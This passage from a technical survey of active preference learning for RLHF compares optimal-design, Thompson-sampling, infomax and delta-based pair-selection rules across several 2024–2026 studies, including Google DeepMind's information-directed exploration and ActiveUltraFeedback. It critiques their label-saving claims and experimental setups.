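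### Optimal design: fixing the comparisons in advance

With linear rewards, b depends on which pairs the oracle has compared, and if V is used instead of H it doesn't depend on who won. A developer can therefore plan every comparison before buying any labels. An *optimal design* is the set of proportions π, one for each candidate pair, that makes the largest remaining uncertainty as small as possible:

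minimise over π: the maximum over z of zᵀ V_π⁻¹ z, where V_π is the average of zzᵀ under π

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same proportions also maximise the determinant of V_π, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. The smallest achievable maximum is d, and a design can achieve it with at most d(d + 1)/2 different comparisons. With 10 features, that is 55, however large the pool.

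In APO's example, the optimal design assigns half the labels to the unusual prompt and half to the others. The largest value of b² after n labels is then 2/n. With N prompts, random choice gives N/n in expectation, which is 50,000 times as large when N is 100,000.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem from single items to lists of responses. When people rate every response in a list, the largest squared prediction error for a list falls as d²/n, ignoring logarithms. In one example, the same argument yields only d · L/n when lists are chosen at random, where L is the number of lists. The method also covers people ranking the responses instead of rating them, and ranking a list of two is an ordinary comparison.

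For pairs, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, compute the design once, collect all the labels and fit the reward model once. They prove that no method can improve on this worst-case shortfall by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The proof requires the weights and features to have length at most 1, so no reward gap can exceed 2 and κ, the source of the exponential factor in other bounds, stays below 10.

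Choosing all the comparisons in advance suits human annotation, because vendors can work through the list in any order and nobody has to retrain a model between batches. But early labels can't influence later choices, so annotators keep labelling pairs whose winner is already clear. The comparisons are also limited to responses that existed at the start.

### Spending labels only on undecided pairs

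APO shares part of this drawback, since it keeps labelling the pair with the widest range of plausible reward gaps even when every value in the range favours the same response. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose labelling only pairs whose winner is still in doubt. If the estimated gap is 4 ± 2, the first response is better throughout the range and another label isn't needed. If the gap is 0.1 ± 0.6, the winner could be either response. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

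half-width of the range − |estimated gap|

which is −2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. APO's b favours pairs with a large half-width, and ordinary uncertainty sampling favours small gaps. This rule combines the two.

Suppose there are d pairs of responses, each testing a different feature. The reward gap is 1 in every pair except the last, where it is ε. APO spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them to identify the better response in every pair. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, APO needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. This advantage depends on the goal. A developer who cares about reward shortfall could accept a mistake on the last pair, because it would lower the reward by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank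 all responses correctly, not just find the best one.

Their general guarantee covers a more complicated algorithm that recalculates an optimal design in each round and drops pairs once their winner is clear. The main term in its label count is

ρ* = minimum over designs of the maximum over z of (zᵀ H⁻¹ z) / (true reward gap)²

Earlier bounds depend on d and on worst-case constants, and they are the same whether the pairs in the pool are easy or hard to rank. By contrast, ρ* is small when every pair has a clear winner and large when a near-tie is difficult to test. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that ranks every pair correctly with high probability. This bound matches the ρ* term up to constants, logarithms and a factor that grows about thirtyfold as the largest reward gap rises from 1 to 5.

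The full guarantee is less practical than its main term suggests. It assumes linear rewards and a fixed pool without exact ties. The algorithm also has to label all its chosen comparisons again at the end, because the confidence bound doesn't hold when earlier labels influence the choice of later pairs. It needs a warm-up phase too, which by the formula would take more than five million labels in Zhao and Jun's simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features. The version they ran used 75 labels for the warm-up and reused all its labels at the end. It identified more winners with confidence than five alternatives, including APO and random choice, at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels.

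The greedy rule has no general bound, but Zhao and Jun tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained a linear reward model on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, in batches of 50 labels. Over 50 runs, the reward model ranked unseen pairs more accurately with the greedy rule than with the same five alternatives. A rule based on optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

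They also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, then evaluated the choices with two larger reward models. The greedy rule did better on average than every alternative under both larger models, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

None of these experiments trained a language model on the resulting rewards. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the quality of the model aligned with it. APO's film-review experiment suggests that the effect can be weak, since a reward model that needed far fewer labels for the same accuracy led to only a 60% win rate.

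One reason is that accuracy depends only on which response in a pair has the higher reward, but the best policy for the KL-regularised objective also depends on the size of the gap. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 148. A reward model that doubled every gap would still rank every pair correctly but would multiply those odds by about 22,000.

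## Google DeepMind's information-directed exploration: a tenfold saving in simulated labels

Zhao and Jun used their reward models to choose the best of eight responses, without training the language model that wrote them. Google DeepMind took a similar approach in 2024, choosing the best of 100. In 2026 it also trained the language model, and needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of ordinary offline training on 200,000. A simulator supplied all the labels in both Google DeepMind studies.

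### The 2024 comparison

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods for choosing the two responses that the oracle judges. Each round used 32 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Except for passive sampling, each method chose from 100 candidate responses per prompt, written by Gemini Nano, a small Google model.

- **Passive sampling** takes two ordinary samples from the language model.
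- **Boltzmann exploration** uses a single reward model and picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(r/τ). A low τ, or *temperature*, makes it choose almost only the highest-scoring candidates.
- **Infomax** picks the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across a reward ensemble.
- **Double Thompson sampling** is the two-draw form of Thompson sampling, in which each draw is a random member of the ensemble.

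The ensemble consisted of ten small networks on top of a frozen Gemini Nano. To test each reward model, the researchers had it choose the best of 100 candidates for each of 2,048 new prompts. They measured how often the oracle preferred that choice to a single ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five random seeds. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000 labels. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that don't use uncertainty estimates, and it worked best at low temperatures. Comparing the most promising candidates therefore helps even without uncertainty estimates.

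### How the variance score works, and where it goes wrong

Suppose an ensemble has two members, which give four responses these rewards:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 5 | −2 | 2 |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns each member's rewards into a predicted win probability. The score is the variance of those predictions, or their average squared distance from the mean.

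| Pair | Member 1's prediction that the first wins | Member 2's prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 98% | 2% | 0.232 |
| A and B | 73% | 27% | 0.053 |
| A and D | 99.9% | 88% | 0.0035 |
| A and C | 95% | 99.8% | 0.0005 |

For A and B, the mean is 50% and each prediction is 0.231 away from it, so the variance is 0.231², or 0.053.

The pair A and C rightly gets a low score, because both members predict with high confidence that A wins. They disagree only about the size of the reward gap (3 for one and 6 for the other). APO's uncertainty measure could still rank such a pair highly.

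Infomax would send C and D to the oracle, although both members agree that these are the two worst responses. Double Thompson sampling would send A and B, the only responses that either member ranks first. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax fell behind because it collects information whether or not that information helps to find the best response.

They also checked that the ensemble's uncertainty was meaningful. A single reward model predicted individual labels about as well as the ensemble did, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several labels together. If one response is clearly better but the training data don't yet establish which, repeated labels for the pair will mostly agree, and only a model that represents its own uncertainty can predict that agreement.

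### Limits of the 2024 result

The oracle that simulated the labels was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a larger model than Nano. It agreed with about 75% of the human choices in held-out data. Its labels were noisy, and two labels for the same pair matched only 62% of the time on average. Dwaracherla and colleagues intended this noise to resemble labels from many different people.

Two features of the design may have made passive sampling look worse than it would in practice. First, the test depended on ranking the best of 100 candidates, while passive sampling collected labels mainly on average ones. Second, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,200 labels. Passive sampling had therefore discarded almost nine-tenths of its labels by the time it had collected 30,000, while double Thompson sampling reached the same performance before discarding any.

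Choosing from 100 candidates also requires generating 50 times as many responses per label as passive sampling. The study didn't train the language model, so it couldn't show whether a better reward model would lead to a better policy.

### The 2026 algorithm

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a larger experiment that trained the reward model and the language model together. The language model was a version of Gemma with about nine billion parameters. Each step of the algorithm has four parts:

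1. Take 64 prompts and sample 16 responses to each from the current language model.
2. For each prompt, compute the variance score for all 120 possible pairs, and send the pair with the highest score to the oracle.
3. Update the reward model on the 64 new labels.
4. Update the language model using the reward model's scores, first on responses to these prompts and then on responses to 64 new prompts.

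The second set of prompts needs no labels because the reward model can score any number of further responses, whereas DPO trains the language model only on pairs that the oracle has judged. With 64 labels, the algorithm trains the language model on 512 pairs, counting each pair once in each direction. It generates 32 responses per label, the same number as APL's margin rule on Reddit summaries.

The algorithm chooses response pairs but not prompts, so every prompt in a batch uses one label, even if its 16 responses are nearly the same. The researchers list prompt selection as future work.

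### A reward model with 100 opinions

The reward model is an *epistemic neural network*, a design from *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). Besides the prompt and the response, it takes a third input called the *epistemic index*, z. Each value of z gives a different reward function, so choosing z at random draws one plausible reward function with little compute.

In the 2026 model, z runs from 0 to 100. At z = 0, the model uses only its main output head, which also supplies the scores for training the language model. For any other value, it adds the outputs of two small networks:

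score for member z = main score + prior network z + differential network z

A *prior network* has random weights that never change. A *differential network* also starts with random weights but learns from the labels. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same division, and there the untrained part supplies the initial variation between values of z.

Suppose one prior network favours formal answers over casual ones by 2 units and another favours casual answers by 2 units. If many labels show that people like both equally, the differential networks learn to cancel these biases and the ensemble members come to agree. Without labels comparing the two styles, the biases remain and the members continue to disagree.

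The 200 extra networks add only a few per cent to the size of the model. All of them use the same internal features, which only the main head's training can change, so they can all miss the same things.

### Which pairs the rule selects

The researchers give examples from the start of training, before the ensemble has learned from any labels. One prompt asks whether a comment about the water in lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral", so a label would show which answer is right.

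At this stage, the score mainly measures how much two responses differ in the outputs of a set of random networks. This helps avoid near-copies, but the difference may not be important. A second prompt asks for the main reason behind a 1933 order on gold hoarding. Both responses in the highest-variance pair give the same reason, to free the Federal Reserve to expand the money supply, but explain it differently. Labelling that pair might teach the reward model more about style than accuracy.

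### The affirmative nudge

In online RLHF, performance often rises for a while and then collapses. The 2026 algorithm prevents this with an *affirmative nudge*, a small positive constant ε in the policy update:

change to the model ∝ (signal + ε) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes response y more probable. The signal comes from the reward model, which compares y with the other response in its pair. Suppose the signal is +0.3 for the better response and −0.3 for the worse one, and ε is 0.05. The update then raises the better response with a weight of 0.35 and lowers the worse one with a weight of 0.25. Without ε, both weights would be 0.3.

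Theoretical work on a similar method helps explain why this might stabilise training. The policy update is based on REINFORCE, which usually subtracts a *baseline*, such as the average reward, from each response's reward. Lowering the baseline by a constant has the same form as adding ε. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show that lowering the baseline this way amounts to adding ordinary imitation of the sampled responses, which keeps the model close to text it has evidence for. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, except that the imitated responses come from an older version of the model.

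This is the reverse of XPO's exploration term, which lowers the probability of sampled responses. Cao and colleagues describe the lower baseline as a form of pessimism, the cautious counterpart of optimism. DeepMind's algorithm is thus exploratory when choosing pairs to label and pessimistic when training the model. Nan and colleagues' ENPO similarly combines a separate explorer with a stabilising likelihood term.

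The theory assumes that the responses come from a fixed policy and that training includes a KL penalty, so it doesn't fully cover DeepMind's algorithm. If the responses were ordinary samples from the current model, the nudge would have no effect on average, because the pushes towards different responses would cancel out. DeepMind's algorithm instead trains on the responses with the highest and lowest scores, along with the pair that the oracle judged.

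This selection gives uncommon responses more weight. Suppose the model writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the two have different scores. A set of 16 samples has an 81% chance of containing both, in which case the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses are A and B. B therefore makes up about 41% of the selected responses, and the nudge raises its probability. This could help stop the model from settling on one answer too early, but it happens even when B is worse than A, so the nudge has to be small compared with the signal. Cao and colleagues similarly find that the ideal shift shrinks as data accumulate. In their theorem, it is about 0.005 with 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts.

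### How much of the saving comes from choosing pairs

The experiment compared information-directed exploration with offline, periodic (iterative) and online training. Information-directed exploration adds the reward ensemble and the variance score to online training. Training used about 200,000 prompts, and the oracle was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. The researchers measured win rates against the model before preference training.

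With 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration reached a win rate that the offline method needed more than 200,000 labels to match. At Lambert's prices, that would save about $180,000 if humans provided the labels, but less than $1,800 if a language model did. The cost of generating 32 responses per label would offset some of the saving.

The tenfold figure combines the gain from training online with the gain from choosing pairs. On the published curves, the periodic and online methods do much better than the offline one, but neither matches information-directed exploration. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the study, describes the curves the same way. For a developer who already trains online, pair selection should therefore reduce the number of labels needed by less than a factor of ten.

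Even the gap between the online method and information-directed exploration reflects more than the choice of pairs. The information-directed version also replaces the reward model's linear output with a network that has two hidden layers of 1,024 units. This larger output head could improve the scores used to train the language model, whichever pairs the oracle judges. Running the same reward model with randomly chosen pairs would separate the two effects.

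The researchers also present a mathematics problem that the offline model gets wrong and the information-directed model gets right. The task is to find how far a person walked at 10 km/h, given that they would have covered 20 km more in the same time at 14 km/h. The offline model sets up the correct equation but subtracts d from 7d/5 and gets 3d/5 instead of 2d/5. The information-directed model divides 20 km by the 4 km/h difference, which gives five hours of walking and a distance of 50 km. The researchers chose this example because it was simple and extreme, so it doesn't show how often the method prevents such mistakes.

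### The projected thousandfold saving

The study also projects that a million labels with information-directed exploration would match a billion labels with offline training. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a curve of the same form to each method's win rates:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and b determines how quickly the loss rate falls as n grows. If b were 0.1, ten times as many labels would cut the loss rate by about a fifth.

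When the two methods have different values of b, the ratio between the label counts they need keeps growing. A saving of 10 times at 20,000 labels and 1,000 times at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration. The projection is very sensitive to the ratio of the b values. Starting from the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.5 would give a saving of about 70 times at a million, and 2.5 would give about 3,500 times.

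The curve's form is also doubtful at this scale, because it has win rates approaching 100%. If the original model already answers a factual question correctly and concisely, no amount of training can produce a response that always beats it. In the 2024 study, the win rates of all four rules appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If the same happened here, the fitted curves would fail to predict win rates beyond some point.

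The offline projection extrapolates even further, from about 200,000 labels to a billion. It also assumes that a developer would keep buying labels without updating the model that generates the responses, although iterative collection is already common. A projection against the periodic method would be more relevant to current practice.

### Missing comparisons

The most surprising omission from the experiment is Thompson sampling, which did far better than infomax in the long run in the 2024 study. The 2026 algorithm uses infomax's variance score instead. Infomax may suit the new setting better, because the language model improves during training and produces fewer of the poor responses on which infomax used to waste labels. Only a direct comparison could confirm this. Other groups have tested infomax on responses from a pool of models (ActiveUltraFeedback) and Thompson sampling within online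 DPO (SEA and AERO).

The experiment also does not test XPO or the other exploration bonuses, which are meant to produce responses too rare to appear among the 16 candidates.

No people labelled any comparisons. The Weekly Salt notes that the whole study depends on one simulator, which supplied the labels and also judged the final models. A method that learns the simulator's preferences faster will also learn its mistakes faster, and both raise its win rate. The empty responses in the APL retest showed how serious this problem can be.

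Human labelling would also slow the algorithm down. At 64 labels per update, collecting 20,000 labels would take about 310 rounds, and the system would have to wait for each round's answers before choosing the next pairs. Vendors who deliver labels weekly over six weeks would allow about six updates. A chatbot with many users could collect 64 choices quickly, but its users would have to read pairs selected for uncertainty rather than quality.

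Other researchers can't reproduce the experiment exactly, because the simulator is based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose weights Google hasn't released. They could test the method with an open reward model as the oracle, but the saving might be larger or smaller.

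## ActiveUltraFeedback: nine ways of choosing response pairs compared

In Google DeepMind's 2024 study, double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels as passive sampling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared it with eight other ways of choosing response pairs. DPO improved the model less with pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling than with random pairs, and Infomax did no better. The methods that worked best for DPO paired a strong answer with a weak one.

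### The pipeline and the nine rules

The study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the prompts and candidate responses fixed and changes only how each pair is chosen. It works through about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. A randomly chosen instruction asks each model to be helpful, truthful or honest, which adds variety.
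2. A reward ensemble of 20 small networks scores every answer. The average score is the estimated reward, and the disagreement sets a lower and an upper limit around it.
3. A rule picks two answers.
4. The oracle, the language model Qwen 3 235B, rates each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The answer with the higher average wins.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far.

Melikidze and colleagues use the ensemble only to help choose the data. They then train two fresh copies of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on the finished dataset, one with DPO and one as a reward model.

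Several rules use the limits to compute a range for the chance that one answer beats another:

highest plausible chance that A beats B = σ(upper limit of A − lower limit of B)

lowest plausible chance = σ(lower limit of A − upper limit of B)

| Rule | Pair it picks | Answers the oracle scores per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 |
| MaxMin | The oracle's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers | 30 |
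| UltraFeedback | The best of four random answers, and one of the other three | 4 |
| DeltaQwen | The answer from Qwen 3 32B, assumed better, and the one from Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest range of plausible win chances | 2 |
| Double Thompson sampling | The top answers in two random draws from the reward ranges | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | The answer with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its most dangerous opponent | 2 |
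| DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) | The top answer in one random draw and the bottom answer in another | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the highest plausible chance that one answer beats the other | 2 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB are new. InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from work on dueling bandits, and the study simplifies all three. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, choose the most uncertain pair only from options that could still be the best, whereas the study's InfoMax considers every answer. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, also rule out likely losers before drawing, and call this step essential to their method. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, restrict MaxMinLCB in a similar way in their proof, but not in their main experiments.

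### One prompt, five answers

Suppose only five models have answered a prompt:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Plausible range | 2.8 to 3.2 | 2.5 to 3.1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −1.3 to −0.7 |
| Score the oracle would give | 4.8 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The main rules pick different pairs:

| Rule | Pair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
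| Random | Any of the 10 pairs | All are equally likely |
| MaxMin | A and E | They have the highest and lowest oracle scores |
| InfoMax | C and D | C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 12% to 95% |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B | No other answer can come top in a draw |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B | A's worst case is a 43% chance, against B |
| DRTS | Usually A and E | A comes top in 81% of draws and E bottom in 83% |
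| DeltaUCB | A and D | A's chance of beating D could be as high as 99.1%, against 98.9% for E |

DeltaUCB picks D over E because D might turn out to be even worse, although E has the lower estimate. DRTS explores randomly instead, and picks A and E about two-thirds of the time.

### The delta learning hypothesis

The two new rules rely on a finding by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, they propose that preference training can improve a model even if neither response in a pair is better than what the model already writes, as long as one is better than the other.

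Their simplest experiment uses the number of bold section headings as the measure of quality. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to write more headings, not to aim for three. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect.

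The idea also improved general ability. Geng and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to answers from the 1.5B version, and its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as the oracle, gave 63.0. Geng and colleagues used no oracle to label the Qwen pairs, but when they checked them with GPT-4o, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

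They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Two inaccurate teachers can improve a more accurate student because the difference between the teachers points partly towards the truth. This holds when that useful part outweighs any tendency of the difference to reinforce the student's existing errors.

In tests of 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, performance rose with the average quality gap between the paired answers up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the model being trained worse. DPO lowered the probability of both answers in these pairs, which Geng and colleagues suspect is harmful when both are much better than the model being trained can write.

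### Results for DPO and for reward models

The first three columns of numbers use the oracle's scores to describe the pairs each rule collected. The DPO column gives the average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks: GSM8K, IFEval (following precise instructions), TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. A gain of +0.100 means 10 percentage points. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models.

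| Rule | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Gap | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
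| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for DPO or 0.02 for reward models. By this standard, all three dueling-bandit rules are worse than random choice for DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB are level, and DeltaQwen is slightly ahead of both. Much of the spread comes from AlpacaEval 2, where gains are several times as large as on GSM8K and IFEval. Without AlpacaEval 2, DRTS leads DeltaQwen by 0.083 to 0.077, and the dueling-bandit rules still trail random choice.

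The methods rank differently for reward models. DeltaQwen drops from first to last, while InfoMax, which was among the worst for DPO, is level with DRTS. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB remain significantly below random choice.

Most of the new rules' lead over random choice comes from Focus, one of RewardBench 2's six categories, which tests whether a reward model prefers good, on-topic answers. The category scores on Hugging Face's *ActiveUltraFeedback* page show gains in Focus of 0.553 for DeltaUCB, 0.408 for DRTS and 0.209 for random choice. Their average gains over the other five categories are 0.296, 0.292 and 0.292 respectively.

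### The best response and the most useful pair

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found the best answers, as their designers intended. Even the rejected answers in double Thompson sampling's pairs scored 4.58 on average, higher than the preferred answers in randomly chosen pairs.

This follows from the goal of low regret. Wu and Liu point out that a good learner with this goal eventually compares the winner with itself, and Pásztor and colleagues note that both players in MaxMinLCB's game would choose the best option if they knew the true rewards. The versions in this study must pick two different answers, so they tend to pick the best and the second best.

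Given such a pair, DPO raises the probability of one excellent answer and lowers that of the other. Melikidze and colleagues argue that larger quality gaps give a clearer training signal. If two answers are almost equally good, they differ mostly in wording, in ways that vary from prompt to prompt, so the effects of these differences on the model may largely cancel out.

InfoMax fails for a different reason. Large models score near the top so consistently that the ensemble has little uncertainty about their quality, while small, older models are erratic. InfoMax therefore keeps choosing the erratic ones, and its preferred answers score only 3.67. Double Thompson sampling avoided a similar weakness in Google DeepMind's 2024 study, but there the reward model only had to pick the best of 100 responses, and comparing strong candidates closely helps with that task. DPO, by contrast, needs examples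 of both what to move towards and what to move away from.

The pair with the most informative label is also not the most useful one for DPO. In the example, the ensemble gives A a 55% chance of beating B and a 98% chance of beating E, so the first label would carry almost a full bit of information and the second only 0.13 bits. DeltaQwen uses no labels and has the highest DPO score. The choice of pair may therefore contribute more than the oracle's label. Training on the ensemble's predictions instead of the oracle's labels would test this.

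The ensemble could also draw on earlier preference data, because its networks sit on top of a frozen 4-billion-parameter model that Skywork had already trained as a reward model. The label counts in this study therefore understate how many labels a developer starting without a reward model would need.

The size of the gap explains only part of the results. Random pairs have an average gap of 0.96, well above the point where gains levelled off for Geng and colleagues, yet DRTS gains almost three times as much. The two studies used different oracles, though, so their scales may not match. MaxMin has the largest gap but scores below DeltaQwen. Consistency may matter too, since DeltaQwen always takes the preferred answer from the same model, whereas random pairs mix differences among 30 models.

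That consistency could also explain why DeltaQwen failed with reward models. A reward model can predict every DeltaQwen label by recognising which Qwen model wrote each answer, but that wouldn't help it compare answers from other models. Melikidze and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to a lack of variety.

### How stable the new rules' scores are

Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection for the two new rules with five random seeds. For DPO, the average gains were +0.114 with DRTS and +0.101 with DeltaUCB, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Both averages are lower than the headline scores but more than twice the gain from random choice.

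The evidence for DRTS and DeltaUCB is weaker in the reward-model results. DRTS averaged +0.277 and DeltaUCB +0.282, compared with +0.278 for the single run with random choice, so neither rule has an advantage on these figures.

Tuning may account for part of the drop. The researchers chose the ensemble's settings for each rule from a grid of 12 combinations, using the same benchmarks they report. If all 12 were equally good, the best result would exceed the average by about 1.6 standard deviations by chance. That would be 0.04 for DRTS's reward models, slightly more than the observed drop, but only 0.02 for DeltaUCB, whose score fell by 0.057. Tuning can't explain why InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB lost to random choice on DPO, because they had these settings to tune and random choice did not.

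### How many labels the new rules save

DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed DPO trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule or by any of the dueling-bandit rules. The claim that the new rules need as little as one-sixth of the labels is based on this result. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset.

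By these estimates, this would save money if people label the pairs, but not if a language model does. Generating all 30 answers to every prompt took about 600 GPU hours. For 10,000 prompts, that would be about 100 hours, or $1,000 at $10 an hour. Random choice needs only two answers per prompt, so 60,000 prompts would take about 40 hours and cost $400. The new rules would add about $600 in computation and save 50,000 labels, which would cost $50,000 or more from people, but less than $500 from a language model at Lambert's prices.

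DeltaQwen needs even fewer resources because it uses two answers per prompt and no labels. The study gives little reason to use an oracle for DPO on common tasks. Labels are necessary when model size doesn't predict which answer people want, for example if a company has its own preferred tone.

### Other prompts and other training losses

Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more prompt sets. They also trained on the UltraFeedback pairs with IPO and SimPO instead of DPO. SimPO drops the reference model and adjusts for response length. The table gives average gains on the same four benchmarks.

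| Setting | Random | InfoMax | Double Thompson | DeltaQwen | MaxMin | DRTS | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork prompts (80,000), DPO | +0.033 | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.149 | +0.108 | +0.101 | +0.095 |
| Skywork and UltraFeedback (140,000), DPO | +0.041 | +0.015 | +0.013 | +0.145 | +0.125 | +0.088 | +0.105 |
| Tülu 3 prompts (272,000), DPO | +0.052 | +0.020 | +0.017 | +0.124 | +0.138 | +0.107 | +0.114 |
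| UltraFeedback, IPO | +0.123 | −0.264 | +0.128 | +0.098 | +0.151 | +0.158 | +0.126 |
| UltraFeedback, SimPO | +0.166 | +0.013 | +0.103 | +0.145 | +0.148 | +0.181 | +0.175 |

With DPO, rules that create large gaps do well on every prompt set, and the dueling-bandit rules do worse than random choice. Reward model results again vary more. On Tülu 3's prompts, DeltaUCB led with +0.383, while random choice (+0.360) was about level with DRTS (+0.348). On Skywork's prompts, the dataset's original pairs, which Skywork had curated for reward models, reached +0.377 and beat all nine rules.

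With IPO and SimPO, random choice does nearly as well as the new rules. Under SimPO it trails DRTS by 0.015, which equals the standard deviation across seeds in a separate test of SimPO. The new rules still reach their best results with far fewer pairs.

These results also complicate the explanation for double Thompson sampling's failure. The near-tied pairs that produced so little improvement with DPO gave a gain of 0.128 with IPO, including the largest AlpacaEval 2 gain of any rule. The pairs were evidently useful, but not to DPO as configured. One possible reason is that the IPO runs used a much weaker penalty setting, 0.01 instead of 0.1, although the two losses apply it differently. The gains were uneven. With SimPO, double Thompson sampling raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 54 points but lowered IFEval by 15 and GSM8K by 6. InfoMax with IPO collapsed, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 76%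 to almost zero.

### A model as judge, and answers from other models

No people labelled any pairs. The oracle, Qwen 3 235B, was also one of the 30 models that wrote the answers, so it sometimes scored its own. A benchmark may not show which oracle will produce better fine-tuned models. A Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, against 0.744 for Qwen, but in early experiments the models fine-tuned with Skywork's labels were much worse.

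Melikidze and colleagues computed all the answers and oracle scores in advance, then simulated the selection. This let them compare many rules on identical candidates, but it also meant the candidates never changed during training, and the model in training wrote none of them. The study therefore tests how to choose from a varied collection of other models' answers, not how to find good responses that a model rarely writes.

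The variety of that collection matters a great deal. In a separate test, the researchers ran DRTS with smaller pools of models and trained with DPO:

| Models that supplied answers | Average gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |

A pool of ten well-chosen models keeps most of the benefit with a third as many answers. With only the 15 largest models, DRTS does worse than random choice with the full pool, probably because even the weakest candidates are good. Geng and colleagues found the same problem when they paired two large models.

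Samples from a single model usually differ much less in quality than answers from models of 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, so large gaps may be hard to find in online DPO. This may partly explain why APL, whose margin rule also favours large gaps, gave no consistent gain when Oh and colleagues tested it on responses from the model being trained. Google DeepMind's online algorithm, by contrast, worked well with infomax's score on samples from the current model. It used the labels to train a reward model, so the pairs didn't also have to be good training examples for DPO.

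## SEA and AERO: Thompson sampling run against the alternatives

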